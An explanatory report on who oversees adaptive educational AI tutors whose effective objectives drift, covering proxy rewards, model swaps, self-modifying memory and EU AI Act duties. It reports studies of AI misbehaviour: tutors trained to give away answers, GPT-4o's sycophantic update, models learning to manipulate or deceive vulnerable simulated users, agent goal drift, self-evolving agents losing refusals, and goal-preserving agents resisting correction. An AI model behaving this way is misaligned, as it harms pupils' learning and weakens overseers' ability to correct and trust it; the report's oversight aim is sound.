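# Who Oversees an Educational AI System That Changes Itself: Shifting Objectives, Consent and Accountability

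## How an educational AI system works and what a change of objective means

An educational AI system is software that uses artificial intelligence to teach pupils, mark their work or advise their teachers. Many are adaptive. *A learning curve?* (Samson and Pothong, 2025), a review of AI in UK schools, defines adaptive learning as teaching and material that adjust to an individual pupil's needs and abilities, with immediate help and feedback. An AI tutor that a school approves in September may therefore treat the same pupil quite differently by March. Some of that difference is the adaptation the school paid for, but some may come from a new model, feature or instruction added by the company behind the tutor, and some of these additions change what the tutor works towards in practice.

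In an invented example, a district of 20,000 pupils buys a reading tutor. Pupils read a short passage on a laptop, answer a question about it in their own words and receive the next passage. The vendor promises that the tutor will improve their reading. Its engineers cannot measure reading from one minute to the next, so they build the tutor to increase the number of exercises pupils complete.

Real districts make purchases much like this one. *Schools Spend Billions on AI* (Sequeira, 2026) describes how Sumner County, Tennessee, where middle-school reading scores had stopped rising, tried Coursemojo, an AI tool for teaching literacy. The district used it for five days in one sixth-grade classroom, then in half of its sixth-grade classrooms, and kept it. A pilot like this shows how a product performs during the pilot, but it cannot cover versions the vendor has yet to release.

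### The tutor loop

In an adaptive tutor, an estimator keeps a running estimate of the pupil's ability. A policy, the rule for choosing the next task, selects a passage to match that estimate. After the pupil answers, a grader scores the answer and the estimator uses the score to update its estimate. The cycle then repeats. Kamalov, Sulieman and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning*, argue that every closed-loop adaptive system contains this cycle, whether its estimator is an old statistical formula or a neural network. Hints and pacing rules are part of the policy, while a teacher who steps in acts on the cycle from outside. Kamalov and colleagues add that real products have further parts and that the argument does not prove how any particular product behaves.

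The arithmetic can be very simple. In one version that Kamalov and colleagues simulate, ability and difficulty both run from 0 to 1, and the estimator applies a single line after each answer:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.2 × (score − expected score)

The score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected score is the chance of success that the estimator computed beforehand. Suppose a pupil's current estimate is 0.5 and the next passage has a difficulty of 0.5, so the expected score is 0.5. A right answer raises the estimate to 0.6, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.4. The system then chooses a harder or easier passage to match the new estimate.

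All the tutor's information about a pupil passes through the grader. If the grader marks a correct answer wrong because the pupil wrote it in a dialect, the estimate falls to 0.4, as it would after a real mistake, and the pupil gets an easier passage. Kamalov and colleagues use the term "algorithmic drift" for the growth of such small, uneven errors into large differences between groups. The bad mark changes the tutor's estimate of one pupil but not its rules, so a reviewer who reads the rules will find nothing wrong with them.

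### Tutors that run on a general language model

Developers of older tutors wrote every teaching rule by hand. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single prompt can now produce a fluent conversational tutor. A prompt is a written instruction to a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to generate replies. OpenAI's study mode, for example, turned the general chatbot ChatGPT into a tutor with instructions the company wrote with teachers and other specialists (*Introducing study mode*, 2025). OpenAI chose this method so that it could revise the instructions quickly in response to student feedback, and accepted that it would result in "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations". It planned to train the same behaviour into its main models later.

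The loop is harder to find in language-model tutors. Adak and colleagues coded 88 studies of them. An explicit teaching policy appeared in 62 studies, but only 20 modelled what the learner knew, and 14 used that model to choose the tutor's next action. Only 9 combined an estimate of the learner, an action that depended on it, an explicit policy and a measured outcome. These counts come from research papers, so they do not show how many products on the market lack an estimator, but they give a district enough reason to ask the vendor whether its product has one.

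A language model can converse well and still be poor at estimating what a pupil knows. *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (2025) compares a dedicated knowledge-tracing network with a widely used language model at predicting whether a pupil will get the next question right. The dedicated network scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking, and it beat the language model whether or not the language model had extra training. The comparison covers only one language model and one dataset, and newer models may do better. A separate estimator also helps with oversight because somebody can log its figures and compare them from month to month, whereas a judgement made only within a conversation may leave no figure to log.

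### Who stands behind the tutor

The reading tutor runs on a general model. The company that trained the model, called the model developer, decides when to replace it. The vendor builds the tutor on that model, writes its instructions, chooses what it should maximise and releases updates. Sometimes one company does both jobs, as OpenAI does with study mode. The school authority, here the district, decides whether to buy the tutor and which pupils will use it. Teachers work with it every day and may be able to override a single task. A regulator sets and enforces the rules, where rules exist. Pupils and their parents live with the results but usually had no part in the purchase.

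In practice, a school authority can both buy an AI system and help design it. NPR's *Schools are experimenting with AI with little evidence or policy* (2026) reports that the public schools of Dayton, Ohio, paid the company SchoolAI $72,600 in one school year for several tools, including a chatbot called Jordan for pupils at an alternative school. District administrators designed Jordan with the company and an outside consultant. According to NPR, state and federal government have mostly not intervened.

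Providers, districts and parents have unequal knowledge of these systems. Mark Schneider of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Sequeira that providers always know more than districts do. In the same article, Carol Birks, superintendent in Allentown, Pennsylvania, complained that the whole burden of deciding falls on the individual district. Samson and Pothong found UK schools "overly reliant on marketing materials and hype". Parents know the least and sometimes respond by opposing the technology outright. In *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools*, Keierleber describes a Brooklyn mother who learned from her son that AI reading assessments were displacing physical books in his classroom. She later joined other parents in demanding a moratorium.

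A list of parties does not show who controls what. *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?* (Borchers, Viberg and Kizilcec, 2026) suggests asking, for each decision, who can initiate, veto or override it. The vendor of the reading tutor can initiate a change to the tutor's instructions at any time. The district can veto the change only if it hears of it first and the contract gives it that power. A teacher may be able to swap one passage for another, but this does not change the rule that picked the passage.

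### Stated objective, proxy and effective objective

The stated objective is what the vendor and the school say the system is for, which for the reading tutor is better reading. The proxy is a measurable substitute that the engineers build the system to increase, here the number of exercises completed. The effective objective is whatever the system's behaviour promotes, even if that differs from the stated objective. If the tutor keeps serving short, easy passages because pupils finish more of them, its effective objective is finished passages. The term refers only to a pattern of behaviour and does not imply that the software wants anything.

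The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) draw a similar distinction between a system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider has in mind, and its internal objectives. These objectives can be explicit, such as a quantity the developer has coded the system to maximise, or implicit, meaning that nobody states them but an observer may deduce them from the system's behaviour. Implicit objectives can arise from training data or from the system's interaction with its surroundings. These categories match the three terms closely, but not exactly. The Commission wrote the guidelines to settle which software counts as AI, and they are not binding, but a district that disputes a vendor's account of what a tutor is for can still draw on their official language.

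Proxies for learning are unavoidable, and a good one takes work to build. Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prompt*, needed one for a tutor that Dutch high-school students used in March and April 2026, because students often skip the exercises after a chat, leaving no result to learn from. They had a second language model check each conversation for 14 features, such as whether the student showed understanding, and combined these into a score using weights taken from human-labelled learning outcomes. Across 656 conversations with 359 students, the score averaged 0.599 when the student went on to formal practice and 0.560 when the student did not. The difference is statistically significant but small, and going on to practice is itself only a proxy for learning.

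Other evidence shows how far a stand-in measure can diverge from the goal. Borchers and colleagues cite an experiment in which people learning the programming language Python received more choice and more information. Their engagement and motivation rose, but their learning did not. Adak and colleagues note that tutors tuned to give direct answers can score high on task success but low on teaching quality. Chalkbeat's *Do kids actually use AI tutors?* reports that in middle schools with Khan Academy's AI tutor, Khanmigo, pupils on the Khan Academy platform made faster gains than a comparison group, yet largely ignored the chatbot, asked it off-topic questions or tried to get the answers out of it. A count of chatbot messages would have been a poor guide to what those pupils learned. Dayton's Jordan grades pupils' replies for engagement and authenticity, while district leaders hoped it would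 help pupils open up about their emotions. The district would have to check whether pupils who get high grades have really opened up.

### What "the AI changed its objectives" can mean

A "change of objective" can mean three quite different things. In the most common case in schools, a person at the vendor, rather than the system itself, changes the goal. For example, the vendor may decide that a reading tutor should maximise minutes of daily use instead of completed exercises, or rewrite its instructions so that it gives hints sooner. OpenAI announced in advance that it would revise study mode in this way, but vendors often make no announcement. Apfel, in *Study*, an article for the education news site EdSurge, reports on a review of ten vendors by the nonprofit EdReports, whose chief academic officer said that behind-the-scenes AI updates make it difficult for schools to ensure that a product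 works. Only one of the ten offered third-party evidence that its AI features improved results. A vendor with a strong position can impose changes openly. According to Rubin, in *Google Says Schools Can't Have Search Without AI*, Google told schools that they could keep its search engine only if they accepted its AI tools. Because a person decides on each change of this kind on a particular date, an overseer can ask for the record of that decision.

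In other cases the written goal stays the same but the system's behaviour departs from it. The vendor's documents still promise better reading, but the tutor has learned from pupils' answers, or runs on a new model, or has a fault in its grader whose effects accumulate over the year. The Commission's guidelines cover the first of these under the term adaptiveness, meaning that a system may change its behaviour while in use and produce different results from the same inputs. Adak and colleagues cite research in which tutors set to a given level of proficiency drifted away from it over long conversations. Ordinary products thus have features that could cause such a departure, but how often these change the effective objective in real classrooms is much less certain, since the evidence of Kamalov and colleagues for long-run drift comes from a mathematical model and simulated learners. Because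 the documents have not changed, finding out whether it has happened in a given school requires someone to compare what the tutor does now with what it did before.

Taken literally, the sentence means that the system replaces its own written goal. This would be an extreme form of self-modification, which is any change a system makes to its own parameters, instructions, memory or tools while in use, without a person deciding on it. So far this is mainly a matter for research systems. The tutor that Chang and colleagues tested modifies itself in a more limited way. It contains a router, a small model that chooses which instruction the tutor will follow in a given subject and updates itself from each day's conversations. In history, where it had only four live conversations to learn from, the router fell back on a generally safe instruction instead of the one that scored best, and no person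 made that choice. But educational experts had verified all 20 instructions it could choose from, and the researchers had fixed how conversations were scored. The router could not write a new instruction or change what counted as a good conversation. A system able to do both could replace its own goal, and whether anyone noticed would depend on what the vendor logged.

### The accountability gap

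In the invented district, the model developer retires the model behind the reading tutor in February, and the vendor switches to its successor, which marks informal answers more harshly. Pupils complete fewer exercises, so in March the vendor shortens the passages. By June pupils finish more exercises than they did in autumn but read no better, and those who write in a dialect get easier texts than classmates of equal ability. The model developer never promised anything about reading, and the vendor's contract lets it improve the product. The district approved an earlier version of the tutor, teachers saw completion figures rising, and the regulator received no complaint. In *Bidirectional Human–AI Alignment in Education for Trustworthy Learning Environments*, Shen (2025) argues that policies should define whether vendors, schools or both are responsible when a system errs, but nobody had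 defined this in the district. The term accountability gap describes this situation, in which pupils are harmed and no party has both the duty and the means to prevent, explain or repair the harm.

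## Finding out what in the system can change

A district has to know which changes are possible before it can decide who answers for them. An overseer can find out by making an inventory, a table with one row for each part of the system that can change. Each row records what triggers a change, who can see it and whether anyone can undo it. The overseer can get this information from the vendor's technical documents and the contract, and by asking the vendor's engineers. If the overseer cannot find an answer, they write "unknown", so that the gap is on record before pupils start using the product.

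A single row for "the AI" would hide too much, because one product can work towards several objectives at once and the vendor can change one without changing the others. In eCampus News, an engineer who has spent nine years building learning platforms describes a recommendation system in which some slots are for content relevant to the learner's current path and others are for progression or discovery. The engineer also warns that when a system steers a learner wrongly, the consequences may not surface for months. This is one practitioner's opinion, but it is a good reason to list the possible changes in advance instead of waiting for poor results.

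An AI tutor can change in four ways: it learns to optimise a proxy for its intended goal, a company trains it on users' approval, the vendor replaces its model or instructions, or it modifies itself.

### Learning towards a proxy

Many adaptive systems use reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program tries actions and receives a number, called a reward, after each one. The program becomes more likely to repeat the actions that received the highest rewards. Engineers choose the reward. In the invented reading tutor, it is 1 when a pupil completes an exercise and 0 when the pupil gives up.

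Suppose the tutor can set easy or hard tasks. Pupils complete 90% of the easy tasks and learn 0.2 units of reading from each one they complete. They complete 60% of the hard tasks and learn 0.5 units from each one they complete. They learn nothing from tasks they abandon.

| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the pupil completes it | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Learning from a completed task | 0.2 | 0.5 |
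| Average reward per task set | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Average learning per task set | 0.18 | 0.30 |

The tutor begins by setting easy and hard tasks equally often. Over 100 tasks, pupils complete 45 easy ones and 30 hard ones, and they learn 24 units. The average recorded reward is 0.90 for easy tasks and 0.60 for hard ones, so the tutor sets easy tasks more and more often. Once it sets only easy tasks, pupils complete 90 of every 100 and learn 18 units. Completion has risen by a fifth and learning has fallen by a quarter, although nobody has changed the tutor's written goal.

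The outcome depends on the numbers. If students learned only 0.25 units from each hard task they completed, they would learn 0.15 units on average from hard tasks overall, and a tutor that maximised completion would happen to choose the tasks that taught the most. A proxy such as completion does harm when it ranks the options differently from the stated objective. Somebody has to measure learning separately from completion to find out whether it does.

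Researchers build tutoring systems with rewards like this one. *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (2026) describes a learning agent that governs students' access to generative AI. Its reward includes a large bonus for completing the task, a small penalty for time spent and three further terms based on theories of learning. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) instead rewards only correct answers, and gives more reward for harder exercises. If the easy task in the example lies one step above the easiest item in the collection and the hard task two steps, the average rewards become 0.90 and 1.20, and the tutor chooses hard tasks. Relabelling the hard tasks as 1.4 steps lowers their average to 0.84, and the tutor returns to easy ones. The difficulty labels therefore need their own row in the inventory. This reward is better but still a proxy,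 since the paper presents it as a way to keep students at the edge of what they can do rather than as a direct measure of learning.

The weight given to each part of a reward can matter as much as the choice of parts. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small language model to tutor mathematics, with a second language model playing the student. The reward was the student's success rate after the conversation, minus a penalty if automated judges rated the teaching as poor. Before training, the tutor gave away the solution in 29.3% of conversations. Training with the penalty set to zero raised this to 89.5%, while a penalty of 1.5 lowered it to 5.4%. A larger penalty did not always reduce it, since the tutor gave away fewer solutions with a penalty of 0.75 than with a penalty of 1. Measured by student success alone, the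 tutor trained without a penalty looked better, raising the success rate by 36.2 percentage points, against 21.2 for the tutor with the strongest penalty. A vendor could change this one number in an afternoon, and a school would not find the change in the product's documents.

*ClinTutor-R1* (2025) reports the same behaviour in a tutor for medical students. When the reward emphasised whether a group of students eventually reached the correct diagnosis, the tutor learned to reveal the diagnosis too early. The developers rewrote the reward so that giving the answer away scored poorly, and added a large penalty for leaving dangerous clinical reasoning uncorrected.

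Adding a penalty does not always work. Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *MC-CPO*, simulated a tutor with two actions, one that earned a reward of 1 for engagement and taught nothing, and one that earned 0.6 and did teach. After 20,000 training episodes, the tutor chose the action that taught nothing 99.9% of the time. The chosen rewards made this result inevitable, so it illustrates the mechanism but is not evidence of how common the problem is. A larger simulation with 25 concepts is more informative. In it, adjusting the reward to account for learning, at five different strengths, did not change the tutor's behaviour, because mastery moved too little at each step for the adjustment to have an effect. Barring the tutor from setting tasks whose prerequisites the pupil had not mastered, and capping the amount of activity without learning, helped more. Together, these limits cut an index of the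 problem's severity by less than half, from 70.5 to 39.2.

Olukola and Rahimi also looked for the pattern in logs from real platforms. On Junyi Academy, a Taiwanese site, 26.5% of the 340,988 interactions they analysed were correct answers after which the platform recorded no gain in mastery. On a Chinese mathematics platform the figure was 3.1%. This measure is too loose to prove their claim that engagement can occur without learning in practice, because a pupil who practises something already mastered, or who needs several correct answers to move up a level, produces the same record. It also does not show that a learning system caused the pattern. The evidence for this route comes from education, but its clearest results come from simulated pupils.

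### Training on user approval

A company can also use its users' reactions as the reward. Users tap a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply, and the company uses these ratings in the next round of training to make well-liked replies more likely. The new model then goes to every user, including those who never rated anything. The obvious risk in a school is that a pupil who wants to finish the homework will approve of a tutor that gives the answer.

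The best-documented case comes from outside education. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version was markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The company believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted on Willison's blog (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

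Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the model looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the evaluations and the user trial. It released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April it could see the problem, and late that night it changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the reversal followed widespread complaints from users. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it admitted that its release notes gave too little information.

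This is the company's own early assessment, and it does not show how much the thumbs data contributed. OpenAI also saw cases where the chatbot's memory of a user made the flattery worse. For an overseer, the sequence of events is more useful than the exact cause. The company that trained the model, with far more information than any school has, approved a harmful change because it had tested well, then reversed it within days. A class using ChatGPT in that period would have had a different assistant on Friday than on Wednesday. A vendor's product might have changed too, depending on which version of the model it used, so the inventory should list the exact version and whether the product moves to new ones automatically.

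Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already shown how such training can go wrong for a minority of users. They trained language models on feedback from simulated users in several practical settings, and the models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive to win approval. When only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify those users and behaved properly with the rest. A school pilot could therefore go well and still miss the problem. If 2% of pupils were vulnerable in this way, a district of 20,000 would have 400 of them, but a trial class of 30 would have a 55% chance of containing none. The 2% is a setting in the simulation, not an estimate for children.

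### Replacement by the vendor

The most ordinary kind of change involves no learning. When a model developer retires a model, as in the invented district, the vendor's engineers change the model name in a settings file and perhaps rewrite the tutor's instructions to suit the new model. The pupil's screen looks the same the next morning, but a different model marks the answers and writes the hints.

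The pupil's record carries over when the marking model changes. If a pupil has an expected score of 0.5 and answers correctly half the time, a new model that rejects one correct answer in five will lower the pupil's average score to 0.4. The estimator's formula will then lower the estimate, at first by about 0.02 per answer. By the end of the month the record mixes two standards of marking, and nobody can tell from the estimate alone whether the pupil or the marker changed.

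Some evidence suggests that a different model brings a different teaching style, even under identical instructions. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) studied 2,383 people who received an hour of AI tutoring, an hour of human tutoring or no tutoring for the GRE, a US graduate school entrance exam. All the AI tutors received the same two sets of brief instructions. The researchers checked 1,971 of the AI conversations for six teaching behaviours drawn from learning research. Models from the same company scored close together, and the ranges for different companies did not overlap. Reliability also varied. Students disputed about 11% of the answers GPT-5.4 mini gave for its quantitative practice problems, the highest rate in the study.

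Students may learn just as much when a tutor's style changes. As a group, the AI tutors in this study produced learning gains equivalent to those of human tutors. However, the participants were mostly aged 18 to 23, each had one tutor for one hour, and nobody's tutor changed midway. The behaviour score is also biased towards wordy models. A district therefore has reason to expect that a new model will teach differently, but it cannot conclude from this study whether its ten-year-olds will read better or worse afterwards.

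Instructions are quicker to change than models, as OpenAI's Sunday-night repair shows. They are also easier to restore if the vendor keeps dated copies. A vendor can return to an old model only while the model developer offers it.

### Self-modification

A self-modifying tutor can change its memory, prompts, tools or weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts). In the mildest case, which hardly counts as modification, a language model's earlier replies influence its next one because the model processes the whole conversation each time it replies.

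Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested whether such a build-up pulls a model away from its instructions. An agent here is a language model that can take actions as well as answer. Each of four models managed a simulated share portfolio with the goal of either maximising profit or minimising carbon emissions, while news items and emails pushed it towards the other goal. The researchers scored drift from 0 (none) to 1. When the instructions simply stated the profit goal, the models scored between 0.51 and 0.93, compared with 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Adding a few sentences that told the model to pursue only its assigned goal reduced drift significantly in every case.

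In a harder version, the agent had to follow a temporary goal first and then return to its main one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this almost perfectly over more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments), while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of the temporary goal. Most agents drifted further by failing to sell old holdings than by buying the wrong new ones. Arike and colleagues think the main cause is that models imitate the pattern of their earlier actions, but they call the evidence only suggestive.

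Models drift more easily when the pressure appeals to values they already have from training. Arike and colleagues noticed that messages were most effective at causing drift when they invoked helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty. Similarly, *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents broke a rule in their instructions more readily when it conflicted with their trained values. This matters for tutoring because a general model's training favours direct answers, while an AI tutor is often instructed to withhold them. A pupil who insists that giving the answer would be more helpful applies much the same pressure. However, none of these experiments involved teaching, so the parallel is still a guess.

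Later models resist drift better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the share-trading test and found practically no drift over 30 rounds in any model except GPT-4o mini. Each model then took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Several that had been steady on their own continued in the wrong direction, and of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the settings. A second test, in a simulated emergency room, suggested that the effect depends heavily on the task. On this evidence, a vendor that installs a better model but keeps the old conversations could still pass on the old model's habits. The overseer should ask whether stored history is kept when a model is replaced.

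Stored memory carries a larger risk. Vendors of teaching systems have a strong reason to include it. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) calls memory essential for educational agents because they have to track a learner's progress and adapt their teaching over long periods. But memory can change an agent's behaviour even when every entry looks harmless. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents built on seven models collect notes from harmless web and household tasks, without changing any weights, and then gave them harmful requests. All seven complied more often than before. On one test of web tasks, GPT-4o's compliance rate rose from 37% to 50%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's from 17% to 23%.

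To check whether longer prompts alone could explain the rise, the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. The rates stayed close to their starting points, so the content of the notes was responsible. The notes recorded how to complete tasks but not when to refuse. When agents kept collecting notes during use, no model returned to its original level of safety. Adding memories of refusals helped, but it also made the agents refuse harmless requests.

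Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied memory along with the other parts an agent can change. After one coding agent wrote itself strategies over three rounds of ordinary programming tasks, the share of harmful requests it refused had fallen from 99.4% to 54.4%. A simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to treat refunds as the way to earn high ratings. By round 60 its performance on the test questions had collapsed. A tutor that stores which hints pupils rated highly could similarly learn that giving the answer pleases them, though the experiment did not test this.

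Safety also declined when systems changed their tools, working procedures or weights. Eight models wrote small programs for one task and reused them in a second, security-sensitive task. On average, 65.5% of these cases ended unsafely. An automated search for a better working procedure cut one system's refusal rate for harmful requests from 36.3% to 5.6%, although the procedure it chose, taking the best of three attempts, looked harmless. Models trained on their own generated data also became less safe. Further safety training raised one model's score only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before it trained on its own data.

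These experiments mostly measure whether a system refuses dangerous requests, not whether it teaches reading well. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) finds that agents lose earlier skills as they adapt to new tasks, whether the change is to procedures, skills, weights or memory. The loss from memory changes was small, averaging 2.3%, or 0.7% when the system protected entries that had proved reliable. But small losses can accumulate. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a system that loses 1% of its compliance with safety rules at each update, and so about 40% after 50 updates (0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times is roughly 0.6). Nobody measured this in a real system, but it shows why an overseer should compare each new version with the one the school approved, as well as with the version just before it.

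Some of these changes are much easier to undo than others. Shao and colleagues found that models whose memories led them to sacrifice the customer's interests made no unsafe choices when tested with an empty memory. Anyone who can delete the entries can therefore largely undo the change. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as mere references helped less, raising its refusal rate to 66.9%, far below the original 99.4%. Changed weights have no separate entries to delete, so recovery depends on a saved copy of the earlier model.

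Designers can make recovery easier from the start. *Reglos* (2026) presents a personal assistant that only adds to its memory, so older entries remain on record. Separately, while the assistant is offline, a coding agent proposes patches to the software that turns this memory into context for the model, and a fixed evaluator scores them. A tutor built this way would give an overseer a dated list of patches and a scoring rule that the tutor could not change. It would still need a person to approve each patch, and Reglos is not an educational product.

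### Whether a system would keep its goal

Other research examines whether an AI system able to rewrite its own goal would choose to do so. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that such systems will generally try to protect their goals, because a system evaluates every possible action, including adopting a new goal, by its present goal. Suppose the reading tutor could plan in this way and considered switching its goal from completions to learning. It would predict 0.90 completions per task if it kept its present goal and 0.60 if it switched, so it would not switch.

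*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gives a mathematical version of this argument. It describes an agent that modifies itself only if the change strictly increases the value it expects, and proves that such an agent will leave its own goal alone. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), by Everitt and co-authors, examines when the argument fails. It distinguishes changes to an agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) from changes to its utility function (the measure it tries to maximise). An agent will keep its utility function if it foresees the effects of modifying itself and judges the future by the utility function it has now. An agent that judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then has a reason to adopt one that is trivial to satisfy, such as one that gives every task a score of 1. An agent that does not foresee the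 effects of modifying itself may change its utility function by accident.

Neither result shows what a trained tutor will do. Both concern an agent that weighs up modifications and selects the best, whereas the reading tutor applies an update rule after each answer without comparing possible futures. In the worked example, its reward stayed the same but its behaviour still moved away from the stated objective. When the vendor switches models, the tutor has no part in the decision. The share-trading agents' instructions stated their goals plainly, yet some agents drifted with no sign that they had considered changing goals. Even a tutor that did protect its goal would be little reassurance if that goal were the number of completed exercises, because it would resist the correction the school wanted to make.

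### The inventory for the reading tutor

In the summer after the troubled year, the vendor's engineers answer the invented district's questions. Every night, their tutor relearns its rule for choosing tasks. It also keeps written notes on each pupil and automatically uses the model developer's newest model. It cannot write its own tools or instructions, and its weights do not change in use. Pupils can rate hints, but the vendor does not know whether the model developer uses those ratings in training.

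The last column of the inventory needs some care, because restoring software does not restore the records it has affected. If the vendor brings back the old model, the new model's low estimates stay in place until somebody marks the stored answers again.

| Part | What triggers a change | Who can see it | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of each pupil's ability | Every marked answer | Vendor in its logs; teachers as a reading level | Yes, by marking stored answers again |
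| Rule for choosing tasks | Nightly learning from completions | Vendor; the district only if it receives the weekly share of easy and hard tasks | Yes, from a saved copy; the vendor keeps 30 days |
| Reward and the weight of each part | A decision by the vendor | Vendor only | Yes, but the vendor must also restore the task rule that the tutor learned from it |
| Difficulty labels | Editing by the vendor's staff | Vendor only | Yes, if the vendor keeps the old labels |
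| Instructions to the model | Editing by the vendor, possibly within hours | Vendor only; pupils notice just the effects | Yes, within hours |
| General model that marks and writes hints | A release or retirement by the model developer | Model developer and vendor | Only while the model developer still offers the old version |
| Training on pupils' ratings | Unknown | Model developer, if it happens | Only by returning to an earlier model |
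| Notes on each pupil | Every session | Vendor; teachers on request | Yes, by deleting or correcting dated entries |
| Features and default settings | A release by the vendor | District administrators, teachers and pupils | Yes, where administrators have an off switch |
| Tools and instructions that the tutor writes itself | None in the present design | Vendor, if a later release adds them | Not applicable until then |
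| Weights updated in use | None in the present design | Vendor, if a later release adds this | Not applicable until then; would need a saved copy |

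## Checking which duties the law already assigns

For each possible change in the inventory, the overseer needs to know whether the law obliges anyone to act when it happens, and who can enforce that duty. As of October 2026, the answer depends heavily on where the school is. The European Union has the most detailed rules for AI systems that change after sale, but most of them will not apply to schools until December 2027. The United States has no federal statute on AI tutors and relies on privacy, consumer and civil-rights law. England has standards for educational AI, including one against prolonging use, but they are guidance rather than law.

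### Which educational systems the EU counts as high-risk

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems and lists the uses that count in its Annex III. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the current official text, which names four uses in education:

- deciding who gains admission, or assigning people to institutions
- evaluating learning outcomes, including where those outcomes steer a person's learning
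- assessing what level of education a person will receive or can access
- watching for prohibited behaviour during tests

The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* explains that such systems may determine the course of a person's education and working life. The reading tutor evaluates pupils' answers and uses the results to choose the next passage, so it is almost certainly high-risk. A chatbot that explains hard words on request and keeps no marks is probably not high-risk.

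According to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*, an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if its vendor argues that it performs only a narrow or preparatory task. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, and a running estimate of a child's reading ability fits this definition closely. The European Commission also regards software as profiling if it assigns pupils to schools by weighing data such as sibling attendance and commuting distance.

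A vendor that still believes its Annex III product is not high-risk must document its reasons before selling it, register the product and show the document to an authority on request. An overseer can also ask for the document, but the vendor has no duty to give it to a school. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation, provides further guidance but is not binding.

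### What the vendor must do when a high-risk system changes

From 2 December 2027, a vendor must carry out a conformity assessment before placing a high-risk tutor on the EU market. This is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Vendors of educational systems do the check themselves. Among the systems listed in Annex III, only certain biometric ones go to an outside assessor.

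In the technical documentation for this assessment, the vendor must state what the system is "designed to optimise for". For the reading tutor, the vendor would have to record completed exercises as the proxy. None of the other laws in the three jurisdictions requires this so directly. However, the vendor has to provide this documentation only to the authorities, and the school receives only the instructions for use.

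Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the whole Act with the changes of July 2026 marked. Those changes did not alter the central rule on updates. Article 3 defines a "substantial modification" as a change made after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or modify the intended purpose that the provider assessed. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment for a substantial modification, even if the only user is a school that already has the system.

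Article 43 makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. A change is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. The provider must also list these changes in the instructions for use, where the school can read them. Regulators accept similar change plans for medical devices.

The tutor relearns its rule for choosing tasks every night. The vendor could declare this in advance and state that the share of easy tasks will stay between 30% and 60%. If the share then rose to 95%, the change would fall outside the description, and the vendor would have to judge whether it was substantial. But a vendor could instead write only that "recommendations will continue to improve", which would cover almost any change. The Act requires a "detailed description" of planned changes but does not specify how much detail is enough.

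The Act defines intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The intended purpose therefore depends on the stated objective. If the tutor drifts towards short, easy passages while the provider still advertises better reading, its intended purpose stays the same even though its effective objective has changed. An authority would have to show that the drift affected compliance with another requirement.

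The most promising duty is in Article 15. If a high-risk system continues to learn, its developers must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs, as quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu. This describes algorithmic drift well, including the case of the pupil whose answers in dialect lead to easier passages.

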